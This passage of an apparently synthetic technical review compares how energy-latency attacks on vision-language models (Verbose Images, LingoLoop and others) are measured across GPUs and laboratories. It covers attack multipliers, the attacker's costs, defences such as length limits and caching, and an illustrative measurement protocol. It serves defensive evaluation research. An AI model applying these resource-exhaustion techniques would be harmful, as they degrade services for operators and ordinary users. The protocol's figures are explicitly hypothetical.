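Researchers report multipliers partly because joules and seconds depend heavily on the machine. If one GPU uses four times as much energy as another for both ordinary and attacked captions, the difference cancels out in the ratio. Verbose Images is a good test of whether hardware differences cancel out in practice, because three groups have measured the attack on four types of GPU. Gao and colleagues used an A100, Ni and colleagues used an RTX 3090, and Fu and colleagues used a V100, an RTX 3090 or an H100, depending on the model.

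### BLIP-2 on an A100 and an RTX 3090

The version by Ni and colleagues comes closest to a true repetition. They ran the published code for 1,000 steps and kept the original sampling method and limits on colour changes and output length. Both groups used BLIP-2 with the same language model and image resolution and no text prompt. However, the two groups drew different random samples of images, and Ni and colleagues counted words instead of tokens.

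| Quantity | MS-COCO, A100 | MS-COCO, RTX 3090 | ImageNet, A100 | ImageNet, RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, original image | 16.1 J | 67.4 J | 15.4 J | 81.5 J |
| Energy, verbose image | 322 J | 1,433 J | 399 J | 1,593 J |
| Length multiplier | 25.7 | 25.3 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Latency multiplier | 20.4 | 28.7 | 27.7 | 22.7 |
| Energy multiplier | 20.0 | 21.3 | 25.9 | 19.5 |

The energies differ by a factor of four to five, but the length multipliers are within 6% of each other on both datasets. On MS-COCO the energy multipliers are also close, at 20.0 and 21.3.

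That second agreement is partly a coincidence. The latency multiplier was 41% higher on the RTX 3090 than on the A100, but implied power on the RTX 3090 fell from original to verbose images, which nearly cancelled this difference. If power had stayed steady, as it did on the A100, the RTX 3090's energy multiplier would have been 28.7.

The GPUs alone can't explain the gap in latency either. The RTX 3090 has the larger latency multiplier on MS-COCO and the smaller one on ImageNet. If the hardware were the cause, the same GPU should have the larger multiplier on both datasets, since the model and settings are the same.

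Measurements within a single laboratory vary enough to account for much of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues measured BLIP-2 on unattacked MS-COCO images in several experiments with the same GPU and sampling method. Energy per caption ranged from 13.0 to 17.9 joules, although the average caption length stayed between 8 and 9 tokens. Depending on which of these values is the baseline, the energy multiplier for the same verbose images would range from 18 to 25. The RTX 3090 result on MS-COCO falls within this range, so the comparison can't reveal a moderate effect of hardware.

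Counting words instead of tokens may have added to the confusion. On MS-COCO, latency on the RTX 3090 rose more than the number of words did, which could happen if the attacked captions contained more tokens per word. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InstructBLIP, Ni and colleagues found 1.16 and 1.21 tokens per word in ordinary captions, and almost the same in attacked ones. They didn't publish this comparison for BLIP-2, so it's unclear whether the unit matters for that model.

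### A slower GPU that finishes sooner

MiniGPT-4 is a clearer example of latencies that differ greatly between machines while the latency multipliers stay fairly close. On MS-COCO, an attacked request took 67.1 seconds on the A100 and 21.6 seconds on the RTX 3090, although the A100 is the faster GPU and the outputs were of similar length. Ordinary requests differed by about the same factor, at 10.4 and 3.8 seconds, so the multipliers were 6.5 and 5.7.

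The A100 was running far below its limit. It can read the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, from memory in about 9 milliseconds, but it took 206 milliseconds to generate each additional token. Likely causes are a slow form of weight compression or a CPU that kept the GPU waiting for instructions. The descriptions of the two set-ups mention neither the number format of the weights nor the server's CPU, so readers can't tell which mattered.

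Part of the remaining difference in the multipliers comes from the baseline. Ordinary captions averaged 45 tokens in the first laboratory and 53 words in the second. On ImageNet the gap was wider, at 41 tokens and 69 words. The length multiplier there was 7.8 in the first laboratory and 4.5 in the second, even though the attacked outputs were about equally long in both.

The ranking of attacks was more stable than the multipliers. Both groups compared verbose images with NICGSlowDown on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, and found that verbose images produced longer outputs on all three models and both datasets.

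### InstructBLIP in three laboratories

All three groups attacked InstructBLIP with verbose images. Ni and colleagues again used the same settings as Gao and colleagues, but Fu and colleagues allowed 1,024 output tokens instead of 512, used greedy decoding instead of nucleus sampling, ran the attack for 300 steps instead of 1,000, and tested 200 images per dataset.

| Dataset and GPU | Output, original → verbose | Length multiplier | Latency multiplier | Energy multiplier |
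|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, A100 | 64 → 140 tokens | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| MS-COCO, RTX 3090 | 50 → 130 words | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| MS-COCO, V100 | 86 → 332 tokens | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, A100 | 54 → 132 tokens | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, RTX 3090 | 54 → 126 words | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, V100 | 73 → 452 tokens | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Output length hardly depends on the GPU, so differences in the length multiplier must come from the settings, the images or the attack code. Dividing the latency or energy multiplier by the length multiplier removes most of their influence and leaves the effects of hardware, serving software and measurement.

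For latency, this ratio is between 0.94 and 1.12 in all six rows. For energy, it is between 0.95 and 1.00 on the A100 and the RTX 3090, and about 0.74 on the V100. The length multipliers range from 2.2 to 6.2, so the choice of settings and images matters far more here than the choice of GPU.

The higher length limit explains little of the difference, although it is the most obvious candidate among the settings. In the original experiment on MS-COCO, InstructBLIP's captions under attack had a mean of 140 tokens and a standard deviation of 57, so at most about 2% of them can have reached the limit of 512. Raising the limit would therefore hardly have changed the mean. Greedy decoding or a different version of the attack code is a more likely cause. Fu and colleagues did not vary these one at a time on InstructBLIP, so the published results don't allow a firm answer.

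The low energy multiplier on the V100 is also unexplained. Implied power was 87 watts for ordinary images, 70 watts for verbose images and 55 watts for LingoLoop, which produced even longer outputs. The GPU may have drawn less power late in a long output, or the readings for short requests may have been too high.

### Newer models and a second look at LingoLoop

Fu and colleagues also ran Verbose Images on three newer models. On MS-COCO, the three multipliers for each model are almost the same:

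| Model and GPU | Output tokens, original → verbose | Length multiplier | Latency multiplier | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, RTX 3090 | 67 → 395 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, H100 | 89 → 346 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3-8B, H100 | 76 → 362 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Each model ran on only one type of GPU, so the table can't show the effect of hardware. Ni and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B on an RTX 3090, again with nucleus sampling and a limit of 512 tokens, and found multipliers of 3.1 for length and energy and 2.4 for latency. The latency multiplier is low because the baseline was slow. Ordinary captions took 57 milliseconds per word in this experiment, but 45 in the same group's test with greedy decoding on the same type of GPU.

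An unnoticed change in the machine's speed can also distort a comparison within one table. Fu and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty for repeated words would stop the LingoLoop attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When they raised the penalty from 1.05 to 1.10, the attacked outputs stayed at 1,024 tokens and took about the same time, 32.4 and 34.7 seconds. Ordinary captions also stayed about the same length, at 68 and 66 tokens, but took 4.0 seconds instead of 2.6. The latency multiplier therefore fell from 12.5 to 8.6, more plausibly because the ordinary captions ran under slower conditions than the attacked ones than because the penalty partly worked. Generation from verbose images also slowed, from 36 to 59 milliseconds per token.

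Ni and colleagues later repeated LingoLoop itself on two models. Both groups used greedy decoding, but with different limits and GPUs. These are the MS-COCO results:

| Model | GPU and limit | Output tokens, original → attacked | Length multiplier | Latency multiplier | Energy multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | H100, 1,024 | 89 → 798 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RTX 3090, 512 | 82 → 502 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
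| InstructBLIP | V100, 1,024 | 86 → 1,002 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 7.4 |
| InstructBLIP | RTX 3090, 512 | 65 → 495 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

Here the limit explains most of the difference in length, because the mean output in the repetition was at least 97% of the 512 tokens allowed. For InstructBLIP, both energy multipliers are 7.4, although one set of outputs was twice as long as the other. The shorter baseline on the RTX 3090 and the falling power on the V100 together offset this difference, so the equal multipliers do not mean that the attack had the same effect in both laboratories.

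The original paper's text gives the energy for InstructBLIP as 57.30 joules, an increase of 11.7 times, but these are the latency figures, and the 57.30 is in seconds. The measured energy was 3,152 joules, or 7.4 times the baseline.

The different baselines for InstructBLIP also show that greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same ordinary output. In the original experiment, the lengths of captions generated for MS-COCO images with random sampling had a standard deviation of 20 tokens. If the spread is similar with greedy decoding, the mean over 200 images should be accurate to within a few tokens, so chance can't explain a gap of 21 tokens between the baselines. The two groups probably used different prompts, image processing or versions of the model.

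Ni and colleagues also re-evaluated Hidden Tail, the attack with hidden tokens. With colour changes of at most 8 steps, it made the visible output of Qwen2.5-VL 1.6 times as long. Their word count would exclude any hidden tokens, but their energy measurement would include the energy used to generate them, and energy use rose to only 1.5 times the baseline. The weak result is therefore probably real, and it is consistent with the failed test in the original paper.

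### The same attack on a CPU and a GPU

In two older attacks, switching from a CPU to a GPU moved the largest multiplier in opposite directions. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) made small changes to sentences so that translation programs would write much longer outputs. Latency rose by 85 to 3,153% on a CPU and by 76 to 1,953% on a GPU, so the largest multipliers were 32.5 and 20.5. For NICGSlowDown, the attack on captioning models, the largest multiplier was higher on a GPU (3.9) than on a CPU (3.0).

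A GPU speeds up the parallel work of processing an image much more than the small decoding steps that follow. Image processing therefore takes up a larger share of an ordinary request's time on a CPU, so lengthening the caption increases the total time by a smaller proportion.

NICGSlowDown increased the number of decoding steps by up to 5.8 times. If all the largest increases came from the same experiment, the earlier formula for a slowed stage suggests that decoding took up roughly 41% of the time for an ordinary request on the CPU and 60% on the GPU.

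For translation, the input is only a sentence, so encoding it takes little time on either processor. Other overheads, such as copying data and starting each operation, can matter more on the GPU. Suppose an attack makes a translation 34 times as long. If decoding normally took 96% of the time on the CPU and 59% on the GPU, the latency multipliers would be 32.5 on the CPU and 20.5 on the GPU. The difference could also arise because later tokens take longer on a CPU, as the model has more previous text to process, while on a GPU the fixed overhead of each step can hide this growth.

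### Two GPUs of the same generation

Even closely related GPUs can differ in the ratio of fixed energy to energy per step. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared an H100 with an H200, which has 43% more memory bandwidth but a 16% lower peak arithmetic rate. The table gives the energy per output token for requests with ten output tokens, about the length of an ordinary caption. The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts.

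| Model | Requests in the batch | Input tokens | H100 | H200 | H200 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 512 | 6.7 J | 4.1 J | 0.61 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1 | 2,048 | 18.3 J | 12.0 J | 0.66 |
| OLMoE | 1 | 2,048 | 27.7 J | 22.0 J | 0.80 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 2,048 | 3.5 J | 3.4 J | 0.98 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 512 | 1.5 J | 1.8 J | 1.22 |

For ordinary (dense) models, the H200 used between 61% and 84% of the H100's energy in every matching test. For OLMoE, the H200 used less energy than the H100 with a single request and more with a batch of 16 short inputs. So no single conversion factor applies to both kinds of model, even between these two GPUs. The servers also had different processors, so the differences don't come from the GPUs alone.

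A change in baseline energy alters the multiplier only if the energy of the attacked request changes by a different factor. In theory the two factors should differ, because prefill depends mainly on arithmetic and decode on memory. If each phase ran at its hardware limit, and the difference in power between the GPUs were the same in both phases, the fixed energy expressed in decoding steps (*k*) would be 1.7 times as large on the H200.

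In the earlier H200 example with 16 long inputs, *k* was 116 and the energy multiplier was 5.0. On the H100, *k* would be about 68 and the multiplier 7.4. For a caption model with a *k* of 3 and an output that grows from 9 to 227 tokens, the same switch would raise the multiplier only from about 19 to 21. The real differences are probably smaller, since neither phase usually reaches its limit. The choice of GPU should matter more for attacks with long inputs than for attacks with short questions about a photograph.

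The model's size can have a similar effect on a single GPU. Vellaisamy and colleagues' figures for the H200 imply that, with 16 requests of 512 input tokens each, raising the output from 10 to 512 tokens multiplies energy by about 26 for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, but by 20 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Mixtures of experts have particularly high baseline energy use when they process one request at a time. OLMoE uses about as many parameters per token as Llama-3.2-1B, but it also has to select experts and run many small operations. For one request with 512 input and 10 output tokens, OLMoE used 9.2 times as much energy as Llama-3.2-1B. With 16 requests of 2,048 input tokens each, the ratio fell to 1.6, probably because larger batches gave each expert more work. Energy per token also fell more for the mixtures of experts than for the dense models as outputs grew longer.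 A single-request test should therefore give a smaller energy multiplier for a mixture of experts than for a dense model, even if the attack adds the same number of tokens.

### Four platforms under full load

Yang and Armour provide the broadest evidence on how energy changes with hardware, although they studied ordinary requests. They ran the same models and benchmarks on four platforms with vLLM and kept the servers fully loaded. Relative to one RTX PRO 6000, energy was as follows:

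| Platform | Energy relative to the RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|
| GB10, a small desktop computer | 0.53–0.62 |
| GH200, a server chip | 0.61–0.77 |
| Two RTX A6000 cards | 1.9–2.2 |

The ranges reflect different number formats for the weights. Absolute energy depends heavily on the hardware, but the ranking of models by energy was almost the same on every platform, with a correlation of 0.99. The GB10 used the least energy but took much longer because it runs at low power, so latency doesn't necessarily follow energy.

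The same study measured similar inflation without an attack. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs in which the same model answered with and without step-by-step reasoning, which mostly lengthens the output. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average, and they detected no difference in this multiplier between an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a server with eight H100s. This is only indirect evidence that energy ratios carry over between GPUs, because each platform ran a different set of models and a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

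Compressed weights had a less uniform effect. Changing from 16-bit to 8-bit weights reduced energy to 69% of its 16-bit level on the RTX PRO 6000, 79% on the eight H100s and 84% on the RTX 5090. No general correction factor will therefore make energy figures comparable between a laboratory that uses compressed weights and one that doesn't. The multiplier would stay the same only if compression reduced the energy of short and long requests by the same proportion, and Yang and Armour's benchmark totals don't show whether it does.

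## What a comparable measurement has to report

No general correction factor makes energy measurements from different laboratories comparable, so readers have to rely on what each paper reports about its set-up. Researchers also disagree about whether the most important quantity is a count of the work done, the energy used, or the effect on the service's other users.

### Work, energy or failed requests

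The argument for counting work comes from attacks on object detectors. These attacks fill an image with false candidate detections so that removing duplicates takes longer. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose work Gu and colleagues review, assessed four such attacks across 15 detectors and seven hardware platforms. They prefer to count detections because the count, unlike latency, doesn't change with the hardware.

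Gu and colleagues agree in principle but object that Monteuuis and colleagues counted the wrong thing, the detections left after duplicate removal. The software caps that number, and lowering the cap from 300 to 10 reduced the count under attack from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. But the running time of duplicate removal depends on the number of candidates going in, and the software applies the cap only afterwards, so that step may have taken just as long as before.

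Output tokens don't usually have this problem, because each one requires a decoding step. An exception is speculative decoding, in which the software drafts several tokens with little compute and the main model checks them in one pass. The number of drafted tokens it accepts depends on the text, so two outputs of equal length can need different numbers of passes. Gu and colleagues therefore want every time measurement reported with a count of the work done and details such as context length, batch size and cache state.

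Ni and colleagues use energy as their main measure because it reflects both how long decoding lasts and how much power the GPU draws. It is also closer to what an operator pays for. The drawback is that energy depends on the machine and on how the researcher reads the sensor. Their own comparison with LingoLoop shows how much the choice of measure matters. Both attacks ran on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same images, greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens:

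| MS-COCO | LingoLoop | Attack on image and prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 502 | 511 | +2% |
| Energy | 5,056 J | 5,528 J | +9% |
| Latency | 18.8 s | 23.6 s | +26% |

Both attacks nearly reach the token limit, so they are tied by token count. The attack on image and prompt looks a quarter stronger when measured by latency. Its prompt of up to 200 words should add less than a second, so most of the five-second gap has another cause. The implied power was also lower, at 234 watts instead of 270, which suggests the GPU spent more time waiting.

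Some published energy figures are only counts converted to units of energy. For example, Gu and colleagues review a study of spiking neural networks, which process brief pulses instead of continuous values. The researchers in that study calculated energy by multiplying the number of operations by a fixed 23.6 picojoules, and left out static power.

Token counts and joules don't show whether a service fails. An attacker's long output can leave ordinary users almost unaffected, so Wang, Fan and colleagues measured those users' waiting times. Gu and colleagues add goodput, the number of useful requests that the service completes per unit of time. They cite an attack on a chain of models in which protective measures left the operator to choose between letting throughput fall from 0.578 to 0.006 inputs per second and discarding 96.7% of the system's data. If the system discarded the data, the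 latency of the remaining requests might look normal.

Goodput can also reveal a defence's drawbacks. One defence against GateDrain, the attack that sends extra work to a shared cloud service, limits the total number of requests from users who haven't identified themselves. It reduced ordinary users' P99 latency from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the cloud rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unidentified users, up from 2.8%.

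The right measure depends on the claim. A paper that claims higher electricity use needs an energy measurement, and one that claims denial of service needs measurements of ordinary requests under load. Both need the token count so that another laboratory can check whether the attack had the same effect on the model.

### The five dimensions

In their September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues propose five dimensions that every evaluation should report. The last column applies them to the main experiments of Verbose Images.

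| Dimension | What to state | Verbose Images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker can change, knows and may spend | Image only, full access to the weights, 8 colour steps, 1,000 iterations |
| Cost metric | A count of work beside any time, with hardware, batch size and software | Tokens, seconds and joules on an A100, but no batch size |
| Baseline | The benign input, and whether it is an average or a worst case | Average over the original images |
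| Downstream impact | Missed deadlines, completed requests or another result for the whole system | None |
| Interaction with defences | Which limits, filters or monitors were active | A limit of 512 tokens |

The threat model can change the multiplier as much as the length limit does. When Gao and colleagues made verbose images with access to BLIP-2's weights, its captions became 26 times as long. BLIP-2's captions became 16 times as long when the images were made on InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-4, and 4 times as long when they were made on BLIP. In Ni and colleagues' tests, inputs made on one model and used on another multiplied latency by 1.8 to 13.4, with an average of 4.1.

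The difference between an average and a worst-case baseline can be just as large. In an example from Gao and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 writes 10 tokens when a user asks for one sentence about a photograph and 223 when the user asks for details. MiniGPT-4's verbose captions averaged 321 tokens, which is 7.1 times as long as its average ordinary caption but only 1.4 times as long as the detailed description in the example. An operator whose users often ask for details already has to provide for answers of that length.

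For downstream impact, Gu and colleagues ask for the quantities needed to tell whether a slower model would make the service fail, including the deadline, the attacked stage's normal share of the total time, and what the system does with a late result. They call a fivefold slowdown that still meets the deadline "operationally harmless".

The measured effect of a defence also depends on the metric. Ni and colleagues tested a rule that stops repetitive output early. Against their own attack, it reduced energy by 5.8% but output length and latency by only about 2.6% each. Their summary figure of 3.7% averages the three, so it isn't a quantity an operator could measure. The same rule reduced resource use under LingoLoop, which works by repetition, by only 5.7%. This small effect is hard to interpret without knowing how often the rule triggered.

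### The attacker's cost

Gu and colleagues also want papers to report the resources an attacker needs, separating those used once to develop the attack from those used in each attempt. For example, the universal attack on spiking networks needed a single pattern, which took about a minute to compute and worked on every input, but it raised the number of operations by only 9 to 24%. Patterns made for individual inputs raised it by 50 to 160%, and on one dataset each took about four minutes to compute.

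Gao and colleagues measured the energy needed to make one verbose image for BLIP-2 with different numbers of iterations. The last column gives the number of uses after which the victim's total extra energy exceeds the energy the attacker used to make the image.

| Iterations | Output tokens | Energy to make the image | Extra energy per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 6.6 kJ | 119 J | 56 |
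| 500 | 175 | 36.5 kJ | 268 J | 137 |
| 1,000 | 227 | 67.2 kJ | 304 J | 222 |

The strongest image is therefore the least efficient for the attacker. Papers that optimise for the largest multiplier still use it because the multiplier excludes the resources needed to make the image.

This ratio also varies between laboratories. When Ni and colleagues repeated the attack with 1,000 iterations on an RTX 3090, making an image for MS-COCO took 38.3 kilojoules and each use added 1,365 joules, so 29 uses were enough to exceed the energy spent making it. The number of uses needed fell by a factor of almost eight, although the model and attack were the same.

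Gao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make up for the resources spent making an adversarial image by sending many copies of it at once. An operator can respond by storing the model's answer and returning it for repeated requests without running the model again. Ni and colleagues calculate that their servers would avoid overload if stored answers covered 35 to 50% of requests for Qwen2.5-VL, or 65 to 85% for BLIP-2. The attacker would then need new images, and the resources needed to make them would matter again.

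Energy is a convenient common unit for such comparisons, but Gu and colleagues suggest money. Who pays for an attack depends on the pricing. Ni and colleagues note that their attack matters most where users pay a flat rate or nothing, since a customer who pays by the token mainly increases their own bill. The attacker's cost is a weaker indicator of danger for attacks on safety, because someone who wants to delay a single vehicle may be willing to spend a lot.

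### What published papers state

Three of the papers attack image description in similar ways, so their set-ups can be compared item by item. For LingoLoop and the attack on image and prompt, "not stated" means not stated in the main text.

| Item | Verbose Images | LingoLoop | Image and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | A100, 40 GB | V100, RTX 3090 or H100, depending on the model | RTX 3090, 24 GB |
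| Software | PyTorch and the LAVIS library | Not stated | PyTorch 2.8.0, CUDA 12.8 |
| Batch size | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Length limit | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Decoding | Nucleus sampling, 90% | Greedy | Nucleus sampling, 90% |
| Energy method | NVML, formula not stated | Not stated | Final NVML power reading × latency |
| Baseline | Original image | Original image | Original image, ordinary prompt |
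| Images per dataset | 1,000 | 200 | Three samples of 1,000 |
| Runs per input | 3 | Not stated | 3 |

The most important missing detail is batch size. All three papers describe the energy of a single inference, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that requests were run one at a time. Ni and colleagues give the most complete report. They also use the same random seeds for ordinary and attacked inputs, which removes some chance variation from the comparison.

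Reporting tokens, time and energy together lets readers find errors. In one of Gao and colleagues' tables, images made on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 appear to lengthen BLIP's captions to 63 and 49 tokens. Those counts look plausible on their own, but the captions took 45 and 211 milliseconds per token. That is close to the normal speed of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, while BLIP needs about 16 milliseconds, so the two results probably come from the wrong models.

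The other four papers differ too much in task and unit for the same item-by-item comparison:

| Paper | Main quantities | Output length | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkTrap | Output length, server speed | Limit of 4,096 tokens in the main tests | The limit |
| DrainCode | Tokens, latency, energy | Averages of up to 1,024 tokens | The same programming tasks without the attack |
| Beyond Max Tokens | Tokens, energy, other users' throughput | Averages of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query | Ordinary operation |
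| Over-generation benchmark | Tokens, share of outputs that reach the limit | Limit of 16,384 tokens | The context window, and outputs without the attack |

Their server tests also used very different machines, from four consumer GPUs to eight H200s.

Few pairs of results can be compared directly:

- **Verbose Images and LingoLoop:** Fu and colleagues ran both attacks with the same GPU, limit and decoding method for each model, so that comparison is sound. LingoLoop's multipliers can't be set beside those in the original Verbose Images paper, which used a different limit and decoding method.
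- **Verbose Images and the attack on image and prompt:** Ni and colleagues ran both on one type of GPU. The comparison is fair for the cost of a request, but their attacker controls the prompt as well.
- **Verbose Images in its first two laboratories:** The length multipliers for BLIP-2 are comparable. Joules and seconds aren't.
- **ThinkTrap and the over-generation benchmark:** Both relate output length to a fixed limit, but a share of 4,096 tokens and a share of 16,384 tokens mean different things. A comparison would need the same model and limit.
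- **DrainCode and Beyond Max Tokens:** Each can be compared only with the other conditions in its own paper. One programming answer and one long chain of tool calls aren't equivalent requests.

### A protocol for one model

The following protocol is for a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters on one GPU. All its numbers are illustrative.

1. **Record the set-up.** Write down the model version, number format, GPU, driver, power limit, serving software, image size, exact prompt and decoding settings. Switch caching off.
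2. **Choose the inputs before the attack.** Take 200 photographs at random. Prepare an attacked copy and a copy with random noise of the same maximum strength. Keep the images on which the attack fails.
3. **Warm up.** Send 20 requests and discard the results. Measure idle power for a minute, and check the energy counter against the power readings under a steady load.
4. **Measure single requests.** Read the energy counter before and after each block of requests. An ordinary request takes about two seconds, so run it five times in a row. Run each attacked request three times. Alternate between ordinary and attacked blocks, so that a change in the GPU's speed affects both.
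5. **Repeat the attacked requests with a higher length limit.** Ordinary outputs don't need this if none of them reached the first limit.
6. **Calculate the results.** Average the runs for each image first, then the images. Base the standard error on 200 images, not on the total number of runs.
7. **Test a shared server.** Switch continuous batching and the usual caching back on. Send 120 ordinary requests a minute at random times for an hour, first alone and then with attack requests as 5% of all traffic. Repeat with five sets of arrival times, and then with a defence.

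With these numbers, the single-request measurements take less than eight hours of GPU time. The results could look like this, with each multiplier calculated as a ratio of means:

| Input and limit | Output tokens, ± standard error | Outputs at the limit | Latency | Energy | Multipliers for tokens, latency and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,024 | 80 ± 2 | 0% | 2.2 s | 550 J | 1 |
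| Random noise, 1,024 | 82 ± 2 | 0% | 2.3 s | 562 J | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Attacked, 1,024 | 480 ± 27 | 30% | 12.2 s | 2,950 J | 6.0, 5.5, 5.4 |
| Attacked, 4,096 | 1,025 ± 96 | 12% | 25.8 s | 6,220 J | 12.8, 11.7, 11.3 |

A reader can check these figures against each other. The attack adds 400 tokens and 2,400 joules at the lower limit, or 6 joules per token. Raising the limit adds another 545 tokens and 3,270 joules, also 6 joules per token. A very different second value would point to a growing cache or a measurement error. If making one attacked image takes 96 kilojoules, the victim's total extra energy reaches that amount after 40 uses at the lower limit and 17 at the higher one.

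The server test needs its own table. In this test, the ordinary traffic includes some requests for detailed descriptions. The usual limit is 1,024 tokens, and the defence lowers it to 256. An answer counts as useful if it is complete and arrives within ten seconds.

| Condition | P50 | P95 | P99 | Useful answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.0 s | 4.8 s | 6.0 s | 119 of 120 |
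| 5% attack requests | 3.6 s | 9.5 s | 16 s | 115 of 120 |
| 5% attack requests, 256-token limit | 3.1 s | 5.2 s | 6.8 s | 110 of 120 |

In this example, the lower limit brings waiting times almost back to normal. But it also cuts off about 8% of the ordinary answers, so during an attack users receive fewer useful answers with the defence than without it.
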